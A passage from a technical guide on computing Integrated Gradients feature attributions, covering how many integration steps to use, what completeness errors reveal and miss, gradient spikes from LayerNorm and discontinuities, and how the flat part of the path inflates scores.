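For most crystals, 256 steps were enough, and increasing to 512 mainly helped the few that needed more. The study also tested each score separately, calling it stable if adding steps changed it by at most 5 percent of its value plus 10⁻⁴ electronvolts. This test catches errors in individual scores that cancel in the total. The fixed allowance keeps a score near zero from failing because of a trivial change.

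Using a fixed number of steps can also make a comparison between methods fair in terms of computation. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses 200 steps each for standard IG and most of the other methods it compares, with a zero baseline for standard IG. This doesn't show that any of the methods has converged at 200 steps.

A pilot run can help estimate how many steps are needed. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026), which follows a different path from standard IG, found that the completeness error roughly halved with every doubling of the step count. Where that pattern holds, an error of 4 percent at 50 steps implies about 1 percent at 200. The pilot should cover many inputs, because the error for a single input can fluctuate, as it does in the loan example.

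### More steps only where they are needed

In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) used different numbers of points for different baselines. They wanted to explain how uncertain a language model was about its answer to a multiple-choice question. Their models give each answer a lower and an upper probability, and F is the gap between the two, from 0 to 1. The baselines are the embeddings of other questions, called references, and the final scores are averages over many references.

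They started with Expected Gradients. Drawing more samples barely changed the ranking of the tokens on four invented medical questions, with a median rank correlation of 0.995. But the sum of the scores missed the output difference by a median of 0.065, above the limit of 0.01, so they switched to ordinary IG and computed a separate integral for each reference.

For one of the questions, they used 128 references, with 512 points for 123 of them and 2,048 points for the other five, presumably because the completeness errors of those five were still too large at 512 points. They checked the error of each reference before averaging, so that a positive error for one could not cancel a negative error for another. After the refinement, the mean error was 0.004 (limit 0.01) and the largest was 0.025 (limit 0.05).

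The final scores used 73,216 gradient evaluations, which is 12 percent more than 512 points for every reference would take and 72 percent less than 2,048 would. Achara and colleagues did not run the uniform 2,048-point version, so nobody knows how much more accurate it would have been. The limit for a single reference is stricter than necessary for an accurate average, since an error of 0.05 in one of 128 references moves the averaged total by only 0.0004. Some strictness is still reasonable because individual scores can be further off than their total.

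More points also could not fix a problem caused by altering the reference prompt. A path between two prompts requires them to have the same length, so Achara and colleagues had to trim, pad or realign the reference. In one case, adding a decisive test result to the question lowered the model's uncertainty by 0.479 when the model read both versions normally. Measured against the realigned reference, however, the uncertainty rose by 0.003. IG accounted for this rise to within about 0.00001, so the integral was almost exact, but the scores did not explain the 0.479 drop.

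### Stopping below the other uncertainty

All these limits, whether 5 percent or 0.01, are somewhat arbitrary. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) offers a better reason for stopping. The study uses the IG formula with people as the features. F measures how much attention a topic receives on the social network Bluesky, and each user's score is that user's contribution to it. The baseline is zero and the sum follows the midpoint rule. For this particular F the integral has an exact formula, so the error can be measured directly, here for 10,000 users:

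| Steps | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 20 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 300 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

F is smooth, so the error falls at the midpoint rule's usual rate of 1/m². The study uses 30 steps by default for functions that have no exact formula. One of its main results is the share of the total score that goes to the 1 percent of users with the most followers. In small panels of sampled users, that share varied by about 0.03 from one sample to the next. The relative error at 30 steps is 0.00011, which can shift a group's share by only about 0.00011, some 270 times less than the sampling variation. Using 100 steps would have made the integral eleven times more accurate without making the conclusions more certain. Even 10 steps would have been enough, since the error would still be 30 times smaller than the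 sampling variation.

This suggests adding steps only until the quadrature error is small compared with the largest other uncertainty in the reported result. If that uncertainty is s, the quadrature error is e, and the two are unrelated, their combined size is about √(s² + e²). This total is 5 percent larger than s alone when e is a third of s, but only 0.5 percent larger when e is a tenth of s, at which point further steps are pointless.

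The rule becomes stricter when the result is an average over many examples. Sampling error shrinks as the number of examples grows, but quadrature error may not, because a poor quadrature rule can err in the same direction every time. Going from 100 examples to 10,000 makes the sampling error ten times smaller, so the quadrature error would have to become ten times smaller too. The Bluesky study's full dataset of 1.67 million users involves no sampling of users, so the sampling variation of small panels wouldn't justify a rough integral there. The study avoids this problem in its main results by using exact formulas.

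With a fixed budget, examples and steps compete. Suppose the examples vary with standard deviation σ, the quadrature error is c/m with the same sign every time, and there is enough computation for B gradients in total. With m steps there are B/m examples, so the expected squared error of the average is

σ²m/B + c²/m²

This is smallest at m = (2c²B/σ²)^(1/3). Take σ = 0.3, c = 1 and B = 50,000:

| Steps | Examples | Typical error of the average |
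|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.022 |
| 104 | 481 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 100 | 0.030 |

In this example, 500 steps give a worse result than 50 because the budget then covers too few examples. The best step count grows only tenfold when the budget grows a thousandfold. If the quadrature errors differ in sign from one example to the next, they partly average out, and even fewer steps are enough.

### Whether the explanations improve

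A more accurate integral doesn't necessarily make a more useful explanation. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by adding made-up tokens to some of the texts used to train classifiers, so that the tokens alone determined the label. The trained models classified new texts containing these tokens with nearly 100 percent accuracy, while models trained without them did no better than chance. The added tokens must therefore be the most important ones, and a good method should rank them at the top. Precision is the share of the top places that these tokens take.

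Bastings and colleagues compared 100 and 1,000 steps on an LSTM and on BERT, using three datasets and three kinds of planted shortcut. In nearly every configuration, the results differed by no more than 3 percent. The main exceptions were on BERT, with the probability as F and the mask token's embedding as the baseline, when the label depended on two tokens appearing together. In this setup, increasing the steps to 1,000 raised precision from 0.37 to 0.48 on short film reviews and from 0.34 to 0.47 on long ones, but only from 0.27 to 0.29 on online comments.

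Other choices, such as the baseline, mattered much more than the number of steps. With the logit as F and a single planted token in long film reviews, IG's precision on BERT was 0.28 with a padding-token baseline, 0.59 with a zero baseline and 0.99 with a mask-token baseline. For BERT, the length of the gradient at the input did much better overall than any version of IG. It takes one step and no baseline, and it scored at least 0.87 on all nine combinations of dataset and shortcut.

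A ranking test can give the same result whether or not the scores have converged. With BERT and a baseline of zeros, precision was the same for 100 steps, 1,000 steps and the gradient times the input. This could happen if the path scales numbers that go straight into a layer normalization, which brings its input to a standard size. The output would then be the same everywhere on the path except at the baseline. All the gradients would point in the same direction, and their length would grow as 1/α towards the baseline. The sum would never converge. The scores would be 44 percent larger at 1,000 steps than at 100, but their ranking would be the same.

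A newer paper, *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025), uses IG to rank the words in a text by importance, as part of a detector for adversarial texts, which someone has subtly altered to fool a classifier. It tested the detector on news articles, with RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, as the classifier. From 10 to 100 steps, the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.803 to 0.839, with most of the gain between 25 and 50 steps. But a measure of how well the ranking picked out the altered words stopped improving at 25 steps, at about 0.645, so someone using only that measure to choose the number of steps would have stopped too early for the detector.

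*Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) found the approximation error a better guide to the number of steps than comprehensiveness or sufficiency, two common quality measures for text. Comprehensiveness is how much the output changes when the highest-scoring words are removed, and sufficiency is how well those words preserve the output on their own. The study settled on 300 steps, where performance levelled off, most clearly for baselines of zeros and mask tokens.

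The number of steps needed depends on how the scores will be used. In most of Bastings and colleagues' tests, 100 steps found the few most important words about as well as 1,000, and a single gradient can do better than either. Using the sizes of the scores, for example to say that one word contributed twice as much as another, requires an accurate integral.

### The cost of a step

Each step needs one forward pass and one backward pass, and a backward pass takes roughly one to two times as long as a forward pass. So 50 steps take about as much computation as 100 to 150 ordinary predictions, and 500 steps about as much as 1,000 to 1,500. These totals are multiplied by the number of baselines. With 128 baselines and 512 steps for each, explaining a single prediction takes 65,536 forward passes and as many backward passes.

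The points on the path don't depend on one another, so a graphics processor can handle several at once. This takes less time but the same amount of computation, and memory limits how many points can be processed together. In their Expected Gradients runs, Achara and colleagues processed eight samples at a time for a model with 3 billion parameters and only two for one with 7 billion.

Testing several step counts requires more gradient computations, but some integration rules can reuse earlier ones. When the trapezoid rule goes from m intervals to 2m, the new grid includes every old point. Trying 50, 100, 200 and 400 intervals therefore takes 401 gradients, compared with 754 when each run starts from scratch. The midpoint rule can reuse its old points when m triples, but not when it doubles.

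## Checking that the scores have levelled off at the right value

A plateau shows that extra steps have stopped changing the scores, but the scores can still be far from the integral. The completeness error is a good first check for this gap, though it tests only the sum of the scores.

### What the completeness error measures

Take the integrand of each feature, multiply it by that feature's change from baseline to input, and add up the results. This gives a single function of the path position:

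h(α) = (x₁ − x′₁)g₁(α) + … + (xₙ − x′ₙ)gₙ(α)

As in the proof of completeness, h is the slope of the model's output along the path and integrates to F(x) − F(x′). The computed scores all use the same points and weights, so adding them up gives the same sum applied to h. For the right sum,

total of the scores = (1/m) × Σ h(k/m), summed over k = 1, …, m

Subtracting F(x) − F(x′) from both sides leaves the completeness error on the left and the quadrature error of h on the right, so the two are equal. Feng and colleagues prove this for the right sum and continuously differentiable models, and conclude that the completeness error can be used as a proxy for the numerical integration error. The argument works for any of the usual quadrature rules, but the conclusion holds only for the total across features.

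A large completeness error proves that something is wrong, because if the total is off by E, at least one of the n scores is off by E/n or more. But individual scores can still be wrong when the completeness error is zero.

The function F = x₁³ − x₂³ + x₃, with baseline (0, 0, 0) and input (1, 1, 1), shows how badly the check can fail. The right sum gives:

| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Score of x₃ | Total |
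|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.155 | −1.155 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.015 | −1.015 | 1 | 1 |
| Exact | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |

Here h(α) = 3α² − 3α² + 1 = 1, and the right Riemann sum integrates a constant exactly for any number of steps m. With 10 steps, the completeness error is therefore zero even though two of the scores are 15.5 percent off. Someone who checked only completeness would stop after one step, when those two scores are three times their correct values.

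In real networks the errors rarely cancel this neatly, but the total can still be nearly right when the individual scores are not. Suppose an image has 3,072 colour values whose true scores are equal, and each computed score is 10 percent too high or too low at random. Most of the error cancels in the sum, so the total is typically off by only 10/√3,072 percent, or about 0.2 percent. This is how Sotoudeh and Thakur could find average errors of 24 to 45 percent in scores that added up to approximately the right total.

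Lucatelli and colleagues treat their 64-step scores for the hurricane forecasts as the ground truth because the scores almost add up to the output difference. With about 4.8 million input values, the steady pattern as the number of steps doubles is better evidence that the scores are right.

Cancellation matters more when the published score is a magnitude, because positive and negative errors can cancel in the signed total used for the completeness check and still distort the magnitudes. Achara and colleagues rank tokens by the length of each token's vector of scores, and *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* takes absolute values before summing scores over the words of an answer.

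Stable rankings don't guarantee accurate values either. The worst case in Achara and colleagues' tests was a baseline of zero embeddings. The median rank correlation between scores computed with different sample counts was 0.984, but the sum of the scores missed the difference in output between the input and the baseline by a median of 0.64, for an output between 0 and 1.

(Some variants of IG make the total come out right at any step count, so for them the completeness check is empty.)

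### A plateau at the wrong value

For the one-variable network 1 − ReLU(1 − 20x), with baseline 0 and input 1, the score first levels off at the wrong value as steps are added. The output rises from 0 to 1 between α = 0 and α = 0.05 and then stays flat, so the correct score is 1. The gradient is 20 below α = 0.05 and 0 above it. If we take the gradient at the kink as 0, the right Riemann sum with m steps is 20/m times the number of sample points below 0.05.

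| Steps | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0 |
| 21 | 0.952 |
| 40 | 0.5 |
| 41 | 0.976 |
| 64 | 0.9375 |
| 100 | 0.8 |
| 128 | 0.9375 |
| 256 | 0.9375 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 |

The score is completely wrong for the first 20 step counts, but it stays the same, so doubling from 5 to 10 to 20 steps would not reveal the error. Doubling can also mislead at higher step counts. For example, 50 and 100 steps both give 0.8, and 64, 128 and 256 steps all give 0.9375.

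The completeness check catches all of this because there is only one feature, so no errors can cancel. With more features, errors can cancel and the check may miss them. For example, suppose s(x) is the function above and F = s(x₁) − s(x₂) + x₃, again from (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1). The correct scores are 1, −1 and 1, but the right sum gives 0, 0 and 1 for every m up to 20. Both checks pass, because the scores don't change with m and their total is exactly right. Yet x₁ and x₂ appear to have no effect, even though they are the features F responds to most strongly near the baseline.

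Changing the rule reveals the problem. A left sum with 10 steps includes the baseline, where the slope is 20, and gives 2, −2 and 1. Both answers are wrong, but the difference between them shows that the scores have not converged.

### Narrow spikes in language models

In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) looked for such failures in text classifiers. They trained the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa on three datasets: AG News (four news categories), 20 News (twenty news categories) and SST-2 (positive and negative sentences). For each of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, they drew 100 texts at random and computed the completeness error as a share of the output difference. They chose the baseline that spread the outputs most evenly over the classes.

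In the main case, BERT-large on AG News, the total came within 5 percent for more than 60 of the 100 texts by 100 steps, and for 98 by 1,000. In each of the twelve combinations, between 95 and 100 texts reached this level by 1,000 steps. So for most texts, the usual step counts were enough to get the total right at least once.

Several texts were extreme exceptions and had errors above 100 percent even with more than 1,000 steps. At 5,000 steps, some errors still exceeded 700 percent. For one text, the error swung sharply up and down as the number of steps increased. The errors were concentrated on a few words in a text rather than scaling all its words equally. Those few words received contributions that disappeared at a better step count.

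Makino and colleagues attribute this to narrow spikes in the gradient. The gradient is close to zero along most of the path and changes sharply only in a few short stretches, whose position and width differ from text to text. Depending on where its points fall, a grid may sample such a stretch or miss it. One text had its largest error at 270 steps and its smallest at 870, and a plot of its gradient shows a large spike that the 870-step grid sampled and the 270-step grid missed. In another text, both grids captured the change and the errors were small.

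Missed spikes can't explain all of the errors, though. If the output makes its entire rise D within a stretch of width w, a grid that misses the stretch has an error of −100 percent and no worse. The slope inside the stretch is D/w, so a single point that lands there adds D/(wm) to the total, which is more than the whole rise when w is smaller than 1/m. An error of +700 percent at 5,000 steps means a total of 8D, which a single hit would produce if the stretch covered 1/40,000 of the path. The other possibility is a pair of spikes in opposite directions, one hit and one missed. Makino and colleagues suspect something similar for the affected words, namely gradients that oscillate and should sum to zero.

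These percentages need some care. Makino and colleagues define the "ideal" number of steps as the first one at which the error falls within 5 percent, and the error can leave that range again. For 1 − ReLU(1 − 20x) the ideal number would be 21, although the score is only half of the correct value at 40. The count of 98 texts out of 100 therefore overstates how many had converged by 1,000 steps. (Some first crossings will be lucky guesses like those that Sotoudeh and Thakur had to screen out. Such luck can make a completeness error tiny: in the IG scores that *Causal Integrated Gradients* computed on a dataset with 6,941 features, the largest completeness error was about 211,000 times the smallest.)

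Dividing by the output difference can also make a modest error look large. An error of 0.07 is 700 percent of a difference of 0.01. If F is the probability of a class, the difference will be small for any text that gets an ambiguous prediction, because the baseline was chosen to get one too. Makino and colleagues report only the ratios, so nobody can tell how many of the extreme ones come from small differences. It would be better to report the absolute error and the output difference as well.

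A smaller problem is that the formula in their appendix gives m + 1 points a weight of 1/m each. If their code does the same, the weights add up to 1 + 1/m instead of 1. With a constant gradient, this makes the scores 1 percent too large at 100 steps, but a spike right at the baseline would get the full weight of 1/m, as in a left sum.

They advise choosing the number of steps separately for each text, by increasing it until the error falls below a limit. This seems right, and it would save computation on the many texts that need few steps. They also suggest trying powers of two until the error "converges to a constant". This is riskier because the error can stay constant while it is still large, as in the example above, where it is 100 percent from 1 step to 16. It is safer to require a small error at two or more successive step counts, along with stable scores for the individual words.

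### Layer normalization and the zero baseline

Transformers, the type of network behind BERT and most current language models, contain a component that can create a spike at the very start of the path. Layer normalization, or LayerNorm, takes a list of numbers, subtracts their mean μ and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(x)ᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. PyTorch's default is 10⁻⁵, and BERT normally uses 10⁻¹².

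With a baseline of zeros, the point at path position α is αx, so the mean and the standard deviation both shrink in proportion to α. If x has a variance of 1, the output is (xᵢ − μ) × α/√(α² + ε). The second factor rises from 0 to almost exactly 1, and for ε = 10⁻⁵ it makes 90 percent of that rise before α = 0.0065. Its slope is

ε / (α² + ε)^(3/2)

At the baseline this slope is 316. At α = 0.02, the first point of a 50-step right sum, it is 1.2. The sum steps over nearly all of the rise, and a left sum has the opposite problem:

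| Steps | Right sum (ε = 10⁻⁵) | Left sum (ε = 10⁻⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.03 | 6.35 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 3.27 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 1.16 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 1.02 |

The correct value is 1. With ε = 10⁻¹², the right Riemann sum is about 0.000001 at 1,000 steps and would reach only about one half at a million. *LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) proves that, for any fixed number of steps, the right Riemann sum for LayerNorm with a zero baseline goes to 0 as ε goes to 0.

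That result covers only the total of the scores. For example, suppose the input is a long list of numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and ε = 10⁻⁵. For output i, the exact score of input i is about 6.45xᵢ and the other inputs' scores add up to about −5.45xᵢ, which gives the correct total of xᵢ. A 50-step right sum gives about 4.48xᵢ and −4.45xᵢ, so the score of input i is 30 percent too small, while the total is 97 percent too small. The completeness error can therefore also exaggerate the error in the individual scores when the total is a small difference between large contributions. As m increases, the individual scores keep growing slowly, roughly with the logarithm of m, until the points are close enough together to resolve the spike.

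A whole transformer is usually less extreme than a single LayerNorm. BERT adds position embeddings, which tell the model where each token is, before its first LayerNorm. If IG scales only the word embeddings, that LayerNorm never receives all zeros. If the position embeddings have variance v and are uncorrelated with the word embeddings, v + ε replaces ε in the factor above, and with v = 0.01 a 50-step right sum already captures about 90 percent of the rise. Bias terms have a similar effect because they keep the values inside the network away from zero even when the input is zero. This protection disappears if the path also scales the position embeddings, or if it starts from zeros at a LayerNorm that receives no other input.

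Mehri and colleagues measured completeness errors in seven image transformers, using 50 steps, 100 photographs and the logit of the predicted class. The average error was 6.2 logits for IG and 8.3 logits for the gradient times the input. These are absolute errors, so they can't be read as percentages. Mehri and colleagues attribute IG's error to the numerical instability that their theorem describes. This is plausible, but they don't report errors at other step counts, which would show how quickly the error shrinks as steps are added.

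They also tested how well the scores identify the important parts of a picture by removing patches in order of score, highest first, and measuring how quickly the model's accuracy fell. Higher results are better. IG with 50 steps did about as well as the gradient times the input, which needs only one gradient. On ViT-B, a mid-sized vision transformer, IG averaged 36.6 over four datasets and the gradient times the input averaged 37.0, compared with 26.9 for random scores. IG was slightly ahead on ImageNet, at 35.4 against 34.4, and on average over the seven other models, at 32.1 against 30.7.

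LayerNorm may be part of the reason, as it may have been for BERT's unchanged rankings with a zero baseline. The comparison doesn't establish this, since IG could do poorly in this test for other reasons, such as the zero baseline.

### Models whose output jumps

For a spike, however narrow, enough steps will eventually give the right score. This is no longer true if the output itself jumps. (In a ReLU network the gradient jumps but the output is continuous, so the integral still accounts for the whole change.)

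Suppose a bank's model predicts a loss rate of 1 percent for loans below 80 percent of the property's value and 2 percent for loans above that. If a loan rises from 75 to 85 percent, the predicted loss rate doubles, but the gradient is 0 everywhere except at the threshold, where it doesn't exist. IG gives the change a score of 0 with any number of steps and any summation rule, because all the gradients it adds up are 0.

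Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, discuss this problem for the loss forecasts that American banks prepare for regulators and for their accounts. The baseline is the inputs to an earlier forecast, and the aim is to explain why the new forecast differs. They recommend monitoring the completeness error and reducing it with more points or a better rule. But they warn that even continuous quantities such as balances often go into discrete buckets, which makes the derivatives zero almost everywhere. For such inputs they prefer Shapley values, which switch each input from its old value to its new one and average the effect over different orders of switching. This needs no gradients, but the forecasting system must be able to run every mixture of old and new inputs.

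*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (2019) keeps the path and handles the jumps separately. It is designed for models that combine a continuous function with piecewise constant ones, such as decision trees. The algorithm collects every boundary where the path might meet a jump, then measures the jump at each crossing by evaluating the model very close to it. These evaluation points must be close enough that no other boundary lies between them and the crossing. This measures the part of the change that gradients don't capture, but it requires knowing where all the boundaries are.

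If only one input causes a jump, the completeness error reveals it, because the error stays the same however many steps are added. Opposite jumps can cancel in the total and leave no error. For example, let F = J(x₁) − J(x₂) + x₃, where J is 0 below ½ and 1 from ½ upward. From (0, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 1), IG gives scores of 0, 0 and 1, which miss both jumps but add up to the correct total. Even a plot of the output along the path is a straight line. Numerical checks along this path can't find the problem, so it helps to check first whether the model contains thresholds, rounding or decision trees.

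### The tests in order

After the completeness error, the next check that takes the least compute is to plot the model's output along the path. Each point needs only a forward pass, which takes between a third and a half as much compute as an integration step. Gradient samples can miss a narrow spike in the gradient, but the output after the spike still includes the whole change. For 1 − ReLU(1 − 20x), ten gradients at α = 0.1, 0.2 and so on are all 0, while the output goes from 0 to 1 between α = 0 and α = 0.1. The plot can still miss a rise and a fall that both happen between two neighbouring points.

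A stricter completeness check uses the same data. It compares h(k/m)/m with the change in output over each interval of a right sum and adds up the absolute differences, so errors in different parts of the path can't cancel. Computing the gradients already includes the forward passes this needs, except the one at the baseline. Errors in different features can still cancel. For x₁³ − x₂³ + x₃, for example, the output along the path is a straight line, so every interval passes.

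Finding those errors requires the second test, which is to double m and compare the scores feature by feature. Summary measures can miss changes in individual scores. Achara and colleagues accepted two versions of the same scores only if, among other criteria, their cosine similarity was at least 0.99 and their relative distance was at most 0.10. For x₁³ − x₂³ + x₃, going from 10 to 20 steps gives a cosine similarity of 0.9995 and a distance of 0.06, which meets both limits, yet the scores of x₁ and x₂ change by 7 percent. Rank correlation can be even worse when most scores are close to zero, so Lucatelli and colleagues avoided it when comparing maps of scores from trained and randomized models.

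The change in the scores when the number of steps doubles can also be used to estimate the remaining error. If the changes halve with every doubling, the error is shrinking as 1/m, and the remaining error is about as large as the latest change. For x³ with the right sum, the score changes by 0.079 between 10 and 20 steps, and the remaining error is 0.076. If the changes shrink fourfold with every doubling, as they do for the midpoint rule on a smooth model, the remaining error is about a third of the latest change. If the changes follow no pattern, they can't be used to estimate the error, and the scores may have levelled off at the wrong value.

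A third check is to shift the grid or change the rule. Shifting a right sum by half a step adds nothing if the number of steps has already been doubled, because the right sum with 2m steps is the average of the right sum and the midpoint sum with m steps. A better option is to draw a random number u between 0 and 1 and place the points at (k − 1 + u)/m. For 1 − ReLU(1 − 20x) with 10 steps, half of all shifts give a score of 2 and the other half give 0. Their average is the correct score of 1, but their disagreement shows that the grid is too coarse. A randomly shifted grid hits a spike of width w less than 1/m with probability mw, so a few shifts may all miss a very narrow spike. With 1,000 steps and a spike covering 1/40,000 of the path, only one shift in 40 would hit it on average.

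Changing the rule is easier for most users, because the libraries offer it as an option. Comparing left and right sums is a good way to find spikes at the ends of the path, as the LayerNorm table shows. When two rules disagree, the more sophisticated one isn't necessarily more trustworthy. Makino and colleagues found that a plain Riemann sum consistently had smaller completeness errors than Gauss–Legendre.

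The last test is to repeat the calculation in higher numerical precision. Every gradient contains rounding errors, so more steps can't reduce the total error below a certain level. Feng and colleagues' exact sums reached this level in FP32, the standard 32-bit number format. Large language models often run in 16-bit formats, where this level is much higher. One of these, FP16, also can't represent numbers above 65,504. One of Achara and colleagues' calculations on Llama-2-7B returned infinite or undefined values in FP16 but ordinary values in BF16, another 16-bit format. BF16 covers a far wider range but keeps fewer digits, so it prevents overflow without making the sums more precise.

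The way the completeness error changes with m helps to decide which test to run next:

| Completeness error as m grows | Likely cause | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Halves, or better, with each doubling | Ordinary quadrature error | Compare each feature, then add steps if needed |
| Rises and falls sharply | Narrow spikes | Plot the output and shift the grid |
| Stays large and constant | A jump in the output, or a spike that every grid has missed | Plot the output with closely spaced points around the rise |
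| Falls, then stops at a small value | Rounding | Repeat in higher precision |

If the error in the last row drops when the precision increases, rounding was the cause. If the error stays the same, a small jump in the output is a more likely explanation, and adding steps won't remove it.

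## What the flat part of the model's output adds to the scores

Scores can pass every test in the previous section and still look noisy. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using a photograph of a house finch and a black baseline. The bird gets high scores, but so do many scattered pixels around it. If those pixels' scores are part of the integral itself, more steps won't remove them. Many of these scores come from the part of the path where the model's output hardly changes.

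### The early rise

In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues took thirty random ImageNet photographs, scaled each one from black (α = 0) to full brightness (α = 1), and tracked GoogleNet's probability for the top class. The curve flattened for all thirty, including photographs whose final probability was well below 1. For most of them it was flat from about α = 0.2. The logits flattened too, so softmax was not the only cause, and even the values in the intermediate layers stopped changing much. The output of a network that screens molecules for drug activity flattened only in the last tenth of the path, while the output of a small language model fluctuated in the middle and settled near α = 1.

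In the "reflex camera" photograph, the pixels with large gradients lay on the camera at low α, and the area above the camera gained importance only later. The gradients were much larger at low α and almost zero later in the path. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore considered the early gradients "the primary drivers of the final prediction score". If that were true in general, an integral over the whole path would mostly reflect the early, informative part.

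On 82 of 100 test photographs with hand-drawn boxes around the object, IG put a larger share of its scores inside the box than the gradient at the input did. This shows that using gradients from the whole path works better than using only the gradient at its end, but the part of the path where the output is flat could still be making the scores worse.

### Splitting the integral

Miglani and colleagues measured the flat part's contribution in 2020. They split the path at α*, the first position where the output has made 90 percent of its total change. Writing gᵢ for the integrand of feature i,

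Left IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ gᵢ(α) dα from 0 to α*

Right IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫ gᵢ(α) dα from α* to 1

The Left IG and Right IG scores add up to the ordinary IG score. Completeness holds for each part separately, so the Left IG scores sum to 90 percent of the output change and the Right IG scores sum to 10 percent.

They used 2,500 ImageNet photographs, a baseline of zeros (grey, after the usual normalization of pixel values), the logit of the labelled class, and a right sum with 200 steps. They compared the parts by the L2 norm of each (the square root of the sum of the squared scores). They also computed cosine similarities, which are 1 for scores in the same proportions and about 0 for unrelated ones.

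| Network | Average α* | Norm of Right IG ÷ norm of Left IG | Similarity, left and right | Similarity, left and full | Similarity, right and full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.280 | 2.48 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.382 | 1.77 | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.489 | 1.73 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

The flat part of the path, with a tenth of the output change, had scores 1.7 to 2.5 times as large as the rest, and the full scores resembled the flat part's scores more closely. With the split at 99 percent of the change, the flat part's scores were still 1.57 times as large as the rest on Inception-v3 and 1.05 times on ResNet-50, but only 0.76 times on VGG-19.

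The average ratios probably overstate the typical case. For a single photograph, the three similarities determine the ratio of the norms. Applying the same calculation to the average similarities gives about 1.8, 1.4 and 1.3, which suggests that a minority of photographs with very high ratios raises the averages. Even by this calculation, the flat part is larger on all three networks.

Miglani and colleagues attribute the result mainly to the length of the flat part, which takes up 72 percent of the path on Inception-v3. The gradients there are smaller than during the rise but stay well above zero. Some of the flat part's norm could also come from quadrature error, because they report the ratios only at 200 steps.

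They then tested which part gives the better explanation. The first test sets pixels to zero in steps of 10 percent, once starting from the highest scores and once from the lowest, and measures the area between the two output curves. A larger area is better. The second adds small random changes to the photograph and records the largest relative change in the scores over ten tries. A smaller change is better.

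| Network | Area: left / full / right | Sensitivity: left / full / right |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.284 / 0.249 / 0.157 | 0.53 / 0.57 / 0.67 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.171 / 0.146 / 0.088 | 0.77 / 0.81 / 0.91 |
| VGG-19 | 0.142 / 0.128 / 0.081 | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.90 |

Left IG did best on both tests for every network. It beat Right IG by a large margin, but full IG was much closer, with an area 10 to 14 percent smaller than Left IG's.

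### Equal and opposite contributions

A small function shows how a flat output can produce large scores:

F(x₁, x₂) = min(1, 2.5(x₁ + x₂)) + 3(x₁ − x₂)

The baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 1). Both features equal α along the path, so the second term is always 0 and the output is min(1, 5α). It rises to 1 at α = 0.2 and stays there. The second term still affects the gradients, though:

| Part of the path | Gradient for x₁ | Gradient for x₂ | Contribution to the score of x₁ | Contribution to the score of x₂ | Total |
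|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α from 0 to 0.2 | 5.5 | −0.5 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 1 |
| α from 0.2 to 1 | 3 | −3 | 2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| Whole path | | | 3.5 | −2.5 | 1 |

The flat part contributes nothing to the total, but it provides more than two-thirds of the score of x₁ and nearly all of the score of x₂. More steps only bring the sum closer to these values. Taking the slope of the capped term as 0 at the kink, the right sum gives:

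| Steps | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.25 | −2.75 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 3.45 | −2.55 | 0.9 |
| 500 | 3.495 | −2.505 | 0.99 |
| 5,000 | 3.4995 | −2.5005 | 0.999 |

With 50 steps, each score has a quadrature error of 0.05, while the flat part contributes 2.4, or 48 times as much. A midpoint sum with 5 steps is already exact and gives the same scores, 3.5 and −2.5.

In the network 1 − ReLU(1 − x), by contrast, the flat part adds nothing to the score. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a ReLU stays off along the whole path, so every gradient and score is 0. When Sarpong and Commey write that IG with enough steps reduces saturation effects, they mean this kind of flatness, where the gradient is near zero around the input, rather than flatness caused by large gradients that cancel.

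### Logits and probabilities

Softmax adds some flatness of the harmless kind. If p is the probability of the chosen class, the chain rule gives

gradient of p = p(1 − p) × (gradient of the class's logit − average gradient of the other logits)

where the average weights each of the other classes by its probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.006 at p = 0.9938, the final probability in the reflex camera example. That makes the gradients 40 times smaller near the input. It may be why Sundararajan and colleagues, who plotted gradients of the probability, saw them almost vanish at high α, while Miglani and colleagues, who used logits, found them still large.

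Using the probability instead of the logit can also give the flat part relatively more weight. If the probability levels off at 0.6, the factor in the flat part is 0.24, close to its maximum, while early in the rise, when the probability is still 0.01, the factor is only about 0.01. Miglani and colleagues also point out that softmax can either mute the flat part or amplify it.

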